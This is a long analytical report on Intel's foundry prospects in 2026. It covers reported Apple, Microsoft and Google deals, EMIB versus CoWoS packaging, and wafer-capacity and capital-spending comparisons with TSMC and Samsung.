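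Trump also had a financial reason to announce a deal. The US government owned about 10% of Intel, and the shares rose 11% that day, which valued the company at about $670 billion, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). The increase added about $6.6 billion to the government's stake. Still, Trump had discussed Intel with Cook in person, so his post is some evidence that the two companies had reached an understanding, though it gives no product, volume or date.

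In July, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the negotiations, that Intel would make chips for both Mac laptops and iPhones. This supports Kuo's second account, in which the order includes iPhone chips. According to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), the newspaper also expected TSMC to keep most of Apple's work.

### Apple and Samsung

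Apple has held preliminary talks with both Intel and Samsung, and its staff have visited Samsung's plant in Taylor, according to TweakTown's *Apple is reportedly eyeing Intel and Samsung foundries for its A21 chips*, which is based on a Bloomberg report. A hardware enthusiast known as Kepler guessed that one of the two foundries might make the A21, a future processor for the basic iPhone.

Apple and Samsung are not reported to have gone beyond those talks for processors. The deal they were close to signing in November 2026 was for memory. It would guarantee a minimum volume for four or five years from the first half of 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple Close to Rare Long-Term Memory Deal With Samsung* (2026), which cites the Korean newspaper Maeil Business. The first Taylor fab is reportedly fully assigned, so an order for Apple processors there would probably have to wait for the second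 fab unless another customer gave up its share.

### The "first customer"

On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told the TomorrowX Summit in Austin, Texas, that a resilient supply of chips was very important and that, on 18A, "we just signed the first customer". He did not name the company. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, then explained on social media that the customer had signed up for 18A-P.

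This statement comes from a named executive and concerns a signed agreement, so it is stronger evidence than anything published about Apple. But Tan's use of "first" is hard to reconcile with earlier announcements.

| Date | Company | Process | What it involved | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft | 18A | A chip design that Microsoft planned to have Intel make | Microsoft and Intel |
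| September 2024 | Amazon | 18A | A networking chip for AI data centres | Amazon and Intel |
| May 2026 | Apple | 18A-P, according to Kuo | A preliminary agreement | Unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | Socionext | 18A-P | New chips that Socionext would develop | Socionext |
| November 2026 | Unnamed | 18A-P | A signed agreement | Intel |

Microsoft and Amazon had publicly chosen the 18A family two years earlier, when Pat Gelsinger was running Intel, and Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had announced plans for 18A-P in August. Tan therefore cannot have meant that the new customer was the first outside company to choose the 18A family or the first to announce plans for 18A-P. Stan points out that Intel did not explain how the new customer differed from Socionext.

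The most plausible meaning is that this was the first outside customer to commit to volume production. A company can choose a process, pay for test chips and design a product without promising to buy a given number of wafers. Socionext designs custom chips for other companies, so it may want to offer 18A-P to its clients before any of them has placed an order. If this interpretation is right, the Microsoft and Amazon announcements of 2024 had not led to firm volume orders on 18A by November 2026. Intel's accounts are consistent with that, since its foundry earned only $411 million in revenue from outside customers in the third quarter, across all processes and packaging.

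Tan may also have been speaking loosely. He was on stage at a conference, and Ranade corrected his description of the process the same day. Intel's shares rose only 2.6% in extended trading after the news, compared with 13.9% on the day of the first report about Apple. Investors may have already expected the announcement, or doubted that the order was large.

The customer could be Apple, if it turned the preliminary agreement of May into a final contract in November. If Apple had already signed a final contract in the spring, the customer that Intel had "just signed" was probably another company. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, suggested Nvidia, Apple or one of the large cloud companies that design their own chips, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户* (2026). He argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not get enough capacity at TSMC for their server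 processors. Bajarin was guessing, but his argument is sensible because Amazon and Google were considering Samsung for the same kind of chip.

On the same day, Microsoft announced that it would use Intel's packaging, but that agreement is separate from the 18A-P order, according to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Because Intel did not disclose the order's volume or production start date, 박 considers it too early to judge how much revenue the order will bring.

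### Trials that disappointed

Two of TSMC's largest customers had already tried 18A without placing an order. In September 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Broadcom had sent test designs to Intel and received finished wafers. After studying them, Broadcom's engineers and executives concluded that the process was not yet ready for high-volume production. Broadcom said publicly that it had not finished its evaluation.

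Broadcom's trial is weak evidence about 18A-P in 2026. Intel had released the final 18A design kit only in July 2024, so the test wafers came from an immature process. At that stage, customers expect poor yields and look mainly at how fast the foundry is fixing its problems.

In December 2025, Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Nvidia had tested 18A for making its chips and then stopped. Nvidia gave no public reason, and Intel said 18A was progressing well. Panther Lake was almost ready for sale by then, so Nvidia could judge a process close to commercial production.

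Nvidia's decision does not necessarily mean that 18A was a poor process. Nvidia's main products are very large dies, which need a much lower defect density than laptop chips. A month later, DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia might have Intel make some input and output dies for its 2028 processors. The reports are compatible because Nvidia could reject 18A for its GPU dies and still consider a later Intel process for smaller ones.

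Goswami writes that AMD and Intel also held preliminary talks about a foundry deal in 2025 but had not reached an agreement by June 2026. AMD has the additional problem that Intel is its main competitor in PC and server processors.

### Nvidia's $5 billion investment

Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel as a whole, and the investment did not reserve any factory capacity. People often list Nvidia among Intel's foundry customers because of it. Nvidia announced the investment in September 2025 and completed it that December, buying newly issued Intel shares at $23.28 each.

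The two companies also agreed to develop two kinds of product together. Intel is to design and build server processors to Nvidia's requirements, using x86, the family of instructions that Intel and AMD processors use. Nvidia will connect these processors to its GPUs and sell them as part of its AI systems. Intel will also sell PC processors that contain a graphics chiplet from Nvidia.

Neither part commits Nvidia to having Intel make its GPUs. The partnership could still bring work to Intel's factories, because Intel may make the x86 dies itself. But those dies, like Panther Lake, would be Intel's own designs, so making them would not show that an outside designer trusts Intel with its layouts. It would also not free many wafers at TSMC unless the new processors replaced ones that TSMC now makes for Nvidia, such as Vera.

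Nvidia's investment in Intel came three months before the report that Nvidia had stopped its 18A trial. Owning the shares therefore did not persuade Nvidia to use the process. Nvidia can profit from a rise in Intel's share price without ordering any wafers.

### The customers considering 14A

In 2025, Intel warned that it might stop developing 14A without a major outside customer. It did not want to spend billions on the process before chip designers committed to it. The warning put pressure on customers who wanted an alternative to TSMC, but it also made them hesitate to spend two years preparing a chip for a process that Intel might cancel.

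Intel ended much of this uncertainty in 2026 by committing to volume production of its own products on 14A. Customers can now assume that 14A will exist, but they still have to judge whether it will suit their chips and whether Intel will have spare capacity.

In September 2026, analysts at the investment bank Piper Sandler listed eight companies that were evaluating Intel's 14A process. None had committed to it, and several may decide against it. Intel did not release a nearly final design kit until October, so the lack of commitments is not by itself a bad sign.

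The final kit is due by early 2027, so the following year should be a better test of demand. If several of the eight still have no product in development by early 2028, Intel will find it hard to blame the kit. Apple's decision could be an early sign of demand, because Kuo wrote in May that the company was evaluating other advanced Intel processes as well as 18A-P. The plan to use 14A at Terafab is a different kind of commitment, since Musk intends to run that factory himself.

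### The government's shareholding

The US government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025, when it received about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion. It had already promised Intel this money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and under a related defence programme, so the deal gave Intel little new money.

The terms did more to keep Intel in the foundry business than to finance it. According to Intel's announcement, the government's holding is passive, with no seat on the board. The government can also buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry division falls below 51%. By 2026 the shares were worth far more than $20, so Intel's other shareholders would lose heavily if the company sold control of the foundry. This eases customers' doubts about whether Intel will stay in the business, although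 Intel could still cut investment in the foundry without triggering the clause.

The shareholding also creates a conflict of interest, because the government sets tariffs and export rules for Intel's potential customers and has a reason to favour those that buy from Intel. By June 2026 the government's stake had risen in value from about $9 billion to $67 billion, according to Goswami.

### Pressure and tariffs

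In August 2025 Cook was in Washington to argue against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. Apple won an exemption after raising its promised investment in the United States from $500 billion to $600 billion (Fortune, 2025). According to The Wall Street Journal, Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, urged Cook at the same meetings to have Intel make some of Apple's chips.

Accounts of that report differ on how closely the request about Intel was tied to the exemption. 9to5Mac concludes that the administration essentially offered Intel as the way to get the exemption, while Cult of Mac notes that the newspaper did not describe the request as an explicit condition. The passage that 9to5Mac quotes supports the more cautious account, since it says only that Trump and Lutnick "also brought up" Intel. Cook would almost certainly have understood what they wanted without an explicit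 condition, but Apple won the exemption about nine months before anyone reported an agreement with Intel.

The administration "played a key role" in bringing Apple into the talks with Intel, and Lutnick also met Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to encourage them to do business with the company, according to newspaper reports relayed by iDrop News' *The Prodigal Chipmaker Returns*. BNN Bloomberg writes that Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel at Trump's request, but Huang said when he announced the deal that the administration had not been involved. He had good reason to present the investment as a commercial decision, although the sources for the opposite account are mostly unnamed.

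Tariffs alone are a weak reason to choose Intel over TSMC. A tariff on foreign chips would favour any factory in the United States, including TSMC's in Arizona, where Apple expected to buy more than 100 million chips in 2026. Most iPhones are assembled in China and India, so an American-made processor would be exported and return inside a finished phone. Whether using American-made processors lowers Apple's tariff bill depends on how the government treats chips inside imported products. Working with Intel, unlike buying from TSMC Arizona, offers Apple the goodwill of an administration that owns part of Intel.

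### Demand and yield

Optimists about the US government's role think politics can create the customers Intel needs. A new foundry has trouble winning orders without experience, which it gains mainly by filling orders. If political pressure persuades Apple to place a modest first order, Intel can process more wafers, find more defects in its process and show other designers a working product. The government's shareholding also makes Intel less likely to abandon the foundry business.

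Penn was pessimistic about the Apple deal, which he called "a shotgun wedding." He thought Apple would be taking a large commercial and financial risk on a foundry with no track record. A president who persuades a company to sign an agreement still cannot reduce the number of defects on a wafer. If the yield stays low, either Intel sells at a loss or Apple pays more for its chips, and neither would continue for long without further pressure or subsidies.

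The reported terms fit both views. A company might give Intel a small portion of its cheapest chips and keep TSMC for the rest either to please Washington at little risk or as a sincere start towards a second manufacturer. Nvidia's actions support the pessimists more clearly, since it bought the shares but did not continue with 18A.

Apple's order could improve Intel's yield, though probably not by much. Making 31 million chips a year would take fewer than 7,000 wafers a month at the defect density assumed for the Mac chip, and Intel already learns from every wafer of its own processors. Apple's engineers would help more, because they would test the process more critically than Intel's product teams and could demand changes before accepting the chips.

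Apple's later orders will be a better test. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Kuo expects Apple's 18A-P orders to decline that year. To keep Apple as a customer after that, Intel will need to win orders for a newer chip made on 14A. By then, Apple will know the yield, speed and cost of the chips it has already bought.

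## Using Intel for packaging only

A designer can have TSMC make its dies and use Intel only to assemble them. This is less risky than Apple's reported order because it does not depend on 18A, and Intel has joined dies in its own products for years. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that it would use Intel's packaging for chips it designed. Google had reportedly placed a large order five months earlier.

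### Why AI processors need advanced packaging

A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 8.6 cm² in one exposure. Designers of AI processors want more transistors than fit in that area, so they place several large dies side by side. The processor also needs its memory close by. Each stack of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Rubin, has 2,048 data connections, so eight stacks have more than 16,000. The substrate, the plastic and copper board under a chip, normally can't hold wires fine enough for this many connections, but silicon can. Advanced packaging therefore puts silicon wiring beneath the places where the dies meet. Wang (2026), in *Intel takes aim at TSMC's CoWoS lead with EMIB-T*, writes that chipmakers rely more on packaging as gains in transistor density slow.

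Packaging can run short separately from wafers because it needs its own factories, machines and materials. A designer with 1,000 finished wafers and enough packaging capacity for 600 can sell only 600 wafers' worth of processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027. Nvidia accounts for about 60% of CoWoS demand in 2026, and Broadcom and AMD for another 26%, which leaves 14% for everyone else.

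### CoWoS and EMIB

In the original form of CoWoS, TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a sheet of silicon large enough to hold them all. It cuts these sheets from round wafers, so large ones waste a lot of silicon at the edges. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 12 square interposers that are five times the maximum exposure area, but only about 5 that are nine times that area, so the share of the wafer used falls from 73% to 55%.

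TSMC's newer CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon sheet with a moulded layer that contains small silicon bridges, but TSMC still builds this layer as a round wafer. According to 张, C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC was also developing a method called CoPoS to control future costs. CoPoS uses rectangular panels, which waste less at the edges.

Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges instead of an interposer, set into the substrate only where two dies exchange data. Small bridges fill a round wafer efficiently, and Intel claims to use about 90% of the silicon, compared with 60% for large interposers. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip and that CoWoS costs $900 to $1,000 for a processor like Rubin. They warn that EMIB has no production record with outside customers to support the estimate.

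The main weakness of standard EMIB is power delivery. Current has to travel around each bridge through long paths in the substrate, which lowers the voltage. Intel's own server processors could tolerate this, but accelerators with HBM4 draw more current. A new version, EMIB-T, sends power straight up through the bridges.

EMIB-T should also be fast enough for the next generation of memory. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports Intel's figure of more than 12 gigabits per second for each data connection, or about 3 terabytes per second from each memory stack with 2,048 connections. No outside customer has published a measurement from a finished product. Tom's Hardware expects Google and Meta, whose chips need less memory bandwidth, to adopt EMIB before designers of GPUs that depend on high bandwidth.

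| | CoWoS | EMIB and EMIB-T |
|---|---|---|
| What connects the dies | A layer beneath all of them | Small bridges in the substrate |
| Share of silicon used, according to Intel | About 60% | About 90% |
| Cost for a large AI processor, Bernstein's estimate | $900–1,000 | A few hundred dollars |
| Largest size in production, in maximum exposure areas | 5, in mass production | 9, in first batches |
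| Larger sizes in development | 9 and 14 | More than 12, planned for 2028 |
| Outside AI customers in volume production | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and others | None named as of June 2026 |

Intel has shipped more than 150 million products using older versions of EMIB or Foveros, its method of stacking dies, as 권 (2026) reports in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*. This experience is extensive, but it is mostly with Intel's own processors, which seldom carry high-bandwidth memory.

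Packaging with a lower price can cost more overall if assembly often fails, because each failure can waste good dies and memory. TrendForce's *Intel Foundry Gains Momentum as Google Reportedly Orders 3M TPUs* (2026) relays a report that EMIB's yield was around 90%. Suppose, for illustration, that EMIB costs $300 and that CoWoS costs $950 and has a 98% yield. At a 90% yield, EMIB is cheaper only if the dies and memory in the package cost less than about $7,000. If EMIB's yield were 95%, that limit would rise to about $20,000. A designer of expensive accelerators would therefore care more about Intel's assembly yield than about its packaging price.

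### Keeping TSMC's transistors

A designer that moves only the packaging to Intel keeps its TSMC design kit, cell library and licensed circuit blocks. It doesn't have to redo the timing of the whole chip or learn to use backside power. TSMC still makes the wafers and ships them to Intel.

Moving a chip from CoWoS to EMIB still takes some engineering. EMIB needs closely spaced contacts above the bridges and can use wider spacing elsewhere, so a die laid out for CoWoS usually needs a new arrangement of contacts. The designer also has to check the package's power supply, heat and bending, and then qualify the memory again. This work costs least before tape-out, so EMIB suits a new product better than one already in production.

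If TSMC is short of packaging capacity, Intel can turn waiting dies into finished processors. This doesn't increase the supply of N3 wafers, so it doesn't help a designer that can't get enough dies. EMIB could still help indirectly over several years, because TSMC could spend less of its budget on packaging plants and more on wafer fabs.

### Microsoft's agreement

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft and Intel announced a long-term agreement on infrastructure for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft will use EMIB for some of the chips it designs for Azure. According to Rojas, the agreement also secures several years' supply of Intel's Xeon server processors, including the upcoming Diamond Rapids.

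Both companies confirmed the agreement, so it is the firmest evidence of outside demand for EMIB. But they did not identify the chip or disclose its price or production date, and according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026), they gave no contract value or volume either. 권 describes the deal as covering Microsoft's AI chips. The wording Rojas quotes, "Azure first-party silicon", is broader and could also include server processors.

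Microsoft's earlier AI chips, Maia 100 and Maia 200, used both TSMC's wafers and its CoWoS packaging. Microsoft introduced Maia 300 in October 2026. The chip has several dies in one package, and TSMC makes the computing die on N2P, an improved version of N2. If TSMC also makes the EMIB chip's computing die on its newest process, Microsoft will still have to compete for those wafers.

### What Google reportedly ordered

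On 8 June 2026 The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate response from Intel, Nvidia or Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to The Standard's *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in house chips*.

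Accounts of the report differ on what Intel would do. The Standard and Quartz (2026) write that Intel would "manufacture" the TPUs, which could include making the dies. Tom's Hardware describes a packaging order in its headline, but its article also uses the word "build".

The order is almost certainly for packaging. Google placed it after months of testing Intel's packaging, and none of these accounts mentions an Intel process for the TPU's dies. TSMC is also reportedly due to make the main computing part of Google's Icefish processor. Intel could still make a smaller die for Google, but nothing published supports that.

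Neither company had publicly confirmed the order by early December. 권 lists Intel's foundry customers as Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft. 박 reports that in November Microsoft became the first company to disclose that it would use EMIB for its own chips, which means Google had not done so before then. The reported size and date of the order therefore still come only from unnamed sources.

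If the report is right, the order is large even for Google. TrendForce cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of more than 6 million TPUs "between 2027 and 2028" and concludes that Intel would handle about half of the 2028 output. But if the 6 million covers both years, the order would equal about half of their combined output and a larger share of 2028's.

Google would need just as many wafers from TSMC if Intel did the packaging. If each TPU has two 8 cm² computing dies, and spare circuits make 82% of the dies usable, three million TPUs a year would take about 9,500 wafers a month. That is nearly two thirds of the planned capacity of TSMC's second Kumamoto plant.

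In June, Nvidia had not placed an order but was evaluating whether Intel could make a processor with four GPU dies in one package, a design linked to its Feynman platform for 2028. TrendForce relays a report that Nvidia was also testing 18A again, using wafers that several companies share to try out small designs. Feynman's GPU dies are expected to come from TSMC's A16 process, so packaging remains the more likely role for Intel.

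### Orders and revenue

Intel's statements about packaging became more ambitious during 2026. In March David Zinsner said the company was close to deals worth "billions per year in terms of revenue" from advanced packaging alone, up from his earlier figure of hundreds of millions. Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that its backlog of unfilled packaging orders grew again in the first quarter. In July Intel said that the EMIB-T backlog was still growing and that customers would begin to increase production in 2027.

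Intel did not publish the value of the backlog or say how much of it customers must pay for if they cancel. Its accounts show little packaging revenue so far, since all its work for outside customers, including wafers, brought in $411 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Google's reported order alone could bring Intel close to Zinsner's figure. If Intel charged $300 to $500 per package, 3 million TPUs would bring in $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion in 2028. At its third-quarter pace, the foundry takes in about $1.6 billion a year from all outside customers. Packaging could therefore roughly double that revenue before any outside chip on 18A-P reaches high volume, though it would cover only a small part of the foundry's losses.

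### Scarce substrates and larger packages

Intel may not be able to get enough substrates to fill these orders. Lip-Bu Tan said on the company's October call that an industry-wide shortage of advanced organic substrates for EMIB was limiting Intel's own output (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Intel's current Xeon processors use EMIB, so outside customers may have to compete with Intel itself for substrates. Microsoft has an interest in both uses, since its agreement covers Xeon processors as well as packaging.

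EMIB substrates are harder to make than CoWoS substrates because the bridges sit inside them. Larger packages also use more substrate material. Intel's new EMIB-T package measures 120 mm on each side, which gives it 2.25 times the area of a common 80 mm package. Intel told reporters on 4 December that substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target, but it did not give the yield. It plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, Malaysia, over two years starting in 2027. That will add assembly capacity, but Intel will still depend on its suppliers for substrates.

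TSMC and Intel have each claimed to be ahead on package size. In October Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the maximum exposure area and that he believed no other company could do so. In December Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's packaging business, said Intel was the only company to have started producing packages nine times that area. Both claims can be true, because Wei was talking about mass production and Lee was talking about first batches for one unnamed customer.

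Intel has also checked that memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron works in packages of this size. This removes one obstacle for accelerator designers, who may not be able to get all their memory from one supplier. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out that Intel still has to assemble the packages reliably in large numbers. The planned increase in 2027 will test that a year before Google's reported order is due.

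If Intel has trouble, its customers may have to return to TSMC. An analyst asked Wei in October whether TSMC would take on the work if a competitor could not deliver. Wei didn't answer directly, but said his first priority was helping TSMC's customers get their products to market. A designer could not switch back quickly, because it would need CoWoS capacity and probably a new arrangement of contacts on its dies.

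## How much production Intel and Samsung can add

Intel's packaging lines can finish processors sooner, but they cannot add wafers. To get more wafers, TSMC's customers would need capacity at the factories that run 18A and SF2. Those factories are small by TSMC's standards, and Intel needs most of its 18A output for its own processors.

### Wafers a month

The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin to process. TSMC does not publish this figure for each node, so most estimates come from unnamed companies in its supply chain.

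For N3, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of nearly 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter. Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026) forecasts up to 220,000 by the end of the year and 250,000 in 2027, based on an interview with an industry expert. Some of these figures may be for wafers started and others for installed capacity.

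N2 is newer and growing faster. TSMC expects its first-year output to be 45% higher than N3's was. N3 reportedly reached about 60,000 wafers a month by the end of its first year, so Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) puts N2 at around 90,000 by the end of 2026. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산* (정, 2026) cites Taiwan's United Daily News for the same figure and for 110,000 by mid-2027. TSMC also plans to increase N2 capacity by 70% a year until 2028, which would take it from 90,000 to about 260,000.

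Intel's main 18A factory is Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona. Naga Chandrasekaran, Intel's chief technology and operations officer, has said it can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026) converts to about 40,000 a month. That is the finished factory's capacity, part of which Intel planned to leave idle until 18A yields reached a normal industry level in early 2027. Intel's D1X fab in Oregon made early 18A wafers while Fab 52 was starting up, but it is a low-volume fab and is now used mainly to develop 14A.

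Samsung does not disclose the size of its 2-nanometre lines in Korea, but its foundry revenue gives a rough limit on their output. The foundry earned $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If 2-nanometre wafers sold for $20,000 each and brought in a fifth of that revenue, Samsung made about 11,000 a month. If they brought in half, it made about 27,000, but that share is unlikely because the foundry still sells so many older chips.

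Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung aims for around 50,000 wafers a month at Taylor, but gives no date. That looks high for the first fab alone. At the cost per wafer of capacity of TSMC's Kumamoto plant, the $17 billion that Samsung has invested would buy about 15,000 wafers a month. Intel seems to have built more cheaply. In 2022 the investment firm Brookfield agreed to pay up to $15 billion for 49% of Intel's Fab 52 and neighbouring Fab 62, which implies roughly $15 billion for each. At Intel's cost per wafer of capacity, Samsung's $17 billion would buy about 45,000 wafers a month.

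| Wafers a month | End of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | 180,000 | 210,000 by mid-year | 250,000–300,000 | TrendForce; 정; Global Semi Research for the upper 2028 figure | Moderate. Other estimates reach 220,000 for 2026 and 250,000 for 2027 |
| TSMC N2 | 90,000 | 110,000 by mid-year | About 260,000 | Tom's Hardware; 정; calculation for 2028 | High. SemiWiki cites estimates of 80,000 to 140,000 for 2026 |
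| Intel 18A, Arizona | Up to 40,000, part of it idle | 40,000 | 40,000, plus any early output from Fab 62 | Tom's Hardware | Moderate for capacity, high for actual output |
| Intel 18A, Oregon | Small | Small | Small | Tom's Hardware | High. Intel gives no figure |
| Samsung 2 nm, Korea | 11,000–27,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Calculation from revenue | Very high |
| Samsung 2 nm, Taylor | Trial wafers | Volume production begins | 15,000–50,000 | Tom's Hardware; calculation from cost | Very high |

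TSMC's N3 capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to 정. If it reached 180,000 by the end of 2026, TSMC added more capacity at this one node that year than Fab 52 has in total.

### Working chips

Low yields widen the gap. The next table assumes 1 cm² dies, about 640 of which fit on a wafer. The yields for Intel and Samsung come from press reports in late 2026, and those for TSMC are assumptions.

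| End of 2026 | Wafers a month | Yield | Working chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | 180,000 | 90% | 104 million |
| TSMC N2 | 90,000 | 80% | 46 million |
| Intel 18A, if Fab 52 were full | 40,000 | 70% | 18 million |
| Samsung 2 nm, Korea | 11,000–27,000 | 60% | 4–10 million |

Intel and Samsung together could therefore make 15% to 19% as many small chips as TSMC makes on N3 and N2. The true figure is lower because Fab 52 was not full. N2 also fits about a third more logic into each square centimetre than 18A or SF2, so a working N2 chip of the same size can do more.

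Fab 52 has 22% of N3's wafer capacity. At these yields, it could make 17% as many working 1 cm² dies as N3, but only 3% to 7% as many large AI dies of 8 cm² without spare circuits, depending on how strongly defects cluster.

### An order for 15 to 20 million laptop chips

Ming-Chi Kuo first expected Apple to order 15 to 20 million basic Mac and iPad processors a year. At about 240 working chips per wafer, that order would need 5,200 to 6,900 wafers a month.

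That is 13% to 17% of Fab 52's full capacity. If Intel cut its defect density to the 0.1 per square centimetre that TSMC reportedly achieves on its 5-nanometre node, each wafer would give about 355 chips and the share would drop to between 9% and 12%. This would free about 2,000 wafers a month without new machines.

Intel could fit one such order into Fab 52, and probably two. It could not make all of Apple's iPhone processors there. At 240 chips per wafer, 250 million chips a year would take about 87,000 wafers a month, more than twice as many as the factory can start.

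### What Intel can spare

On Intel's October 2026 earnings call, Lip-Bu Tan said he was disappointed that the company had been unable to meet demand for its processors. The shortage was in server chips. Intel's data centre revenue had risen 78% in a year to $7.3 billion (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*), and the company could have sold more. The shortage probably affected cloud companies most, since an executive at a firm that builds systems for ordinary businesses told Martin that he had not seen shortages on that scale.

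Tan gave three reasons for the shortage, and only one of them affects 18A:

- **Intel 3.** Yields on this older process were too low, and wafers took too long to pass through the factory. Intel makes Intel 3 wafers in Ireland, so this problem does not reduce 18A output in Arizona.
- **Substrates.** Intel could not get enough of the boards that EMIB needs. This does affect 18A, because Clearwater Forest, the server processor that Intel makes on 18A, uses EMIB. It limits how many processors Intel can finish, though, not how many wafers it can make. A basic Mac processor would probably not need EMIB at all.
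- **The explosion in Israel.** In October an explosion at an Intel factory there killed two workers and shut the plant. Intel expected to ship fewer 10-nanometre server processors in the fourth quarter as a result. The plant does not make 18A wafers.

The server shortage is therefore weak evidence that 18A was at full capacity. Some 18A wafers may even become available as demand for PCs falls. The main 18A product, Panther Lake, is a laptop chip, and PC makers were cutting orders because memory had become expensive. Intel expected PC revenue to fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth and the slump to last until at least mid-2027.

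These spare wafers would come too early for most outside customers. Apple's first 18A-P chips could arrive in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and the slump may be over by then. Intel could use the wafers for Clearwater Forest in the meantime if it could get the substrates.

Intel's next server processor, Diamond Rapids, will use 18A-P, and Blackwood reports that Oracle, like Microsoft, plans to use it. Intel's server processors now compete for wafers in Ireland, but by the time Apple needs large volumes, they will compete with Apple's chips for 18A-P capacity. Intel earns far more from selling a server processor than from making a cheap laptop chip for another company, so an outside customer would want a contract that guarantees its wafer supply.

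Capacity could be similarly tight on 14A. In April Intel said it had put more of its own future products on that process, partly because advanced wafers were scarce and it wanted more control over its supply (Intel).

Intel can also ease TSMC's shortage without any outside customers. When it moves its own PC processors from TSMC's N3 process to 18A, it frees TSMC wafers for other companies, and Apple and Nvidia don't have to redesign their chips.

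### An estimate for 2028

Suppose that by the end of 2028 Intel can supply outside customers with 5,000 to 15,000 wafers a month, enough for one or two orders the size of Apple's, and Samsung's first Taylor fab is producing 15,000 to 50,000. Together they would supply 20,000 to 65,000 wafers a month, while TSMC would have about 500,000 at N3 and N2.

Intel and Samsung would then add 4% to 13% to TSMC's supply. If yields on small dies were 80% at Intel, 70% at Samsung and 90% at TSMC, they would add 3% to 10% to the supply of working chips. TSMC's share of advanced work could therefore fall from 95% to 90%, as Deutsche Bank forecasts, but only if Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, does well.

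Samsung accounts for most of the estimated range, and much of its new supply already has a buyer. Tesla's contract alone would take about 10,000 wafers a month. The estimate excludes growth in Samsung's Korean lines, for which there is no reliable figure, and Intel's Ohio factories, the first of which is due to start operating in 2030 or 2031.

### Capital spending

TSMC spends about three times as much as Intel on factories and equipment. Intel's 2025 figure comes from Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, and its later figures come from the company's July 2026 earnings call.

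| Company | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion | $75–90 billion, according to analysts |
| Intel | About $18 billion | More than $20 billion | "Significantly above" 2026 |
| Samsung's foundry | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Samsung's foundry budget can't be seen separately because it is part of a chip division that also builds memory factories. Tom's Hardware puts the full Taylor campus, with two fabs, a packaging plant and a research centre, at around $44 billion. Spread evenly from the start of construction in 2022 to the second fab's target date of 2030, that is about $4.9 billion a year, which is less than TSMC spends in a month.

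Intel's capital spending is about as high as TSMC's relative to revenue. Its fourth-quarter forecast implies revenue of roughly $62 billion in 2026, so capital spending will be about a third of sales.

TSMC generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash from its operations in 2025, more than the NT$1.3 trillion it spent on factories and equipment, according to TSMC (2026). Intel had to raise money to pay for its factories. In August 2026 it announced a $20 billion share sale, which Blackwood reports as $23 billion on completion. The extra 15% probably came from an option for the banks to sell more shares, which is usual in such deals.

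That money would pay for about a year of Intel's capital spending at the 2026 rate. Tan told investors that Intel was using it to expand manufacturing. But Intel had also paid $14.2 billion in April to buy back a 49% stake in its Irish factory, which it had sold for $11.2 billion two years earlier. The purchase gave Intel the full benefit of the factory's output but did not increase wafer production.

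A US tax credit covers 35% of the investment in a chip factory, but only if construction begins by 31 December 2026, which gives Intel and Samsung a reason to start new buildings quickly. On a $20 billion fab, the credit would be worth up to $7 billion. The deadline may help explain why Samsung wanted to start its second Taylor fab before the end of the year. A company can qualify by starting physical work and decide later when to buy the machines.

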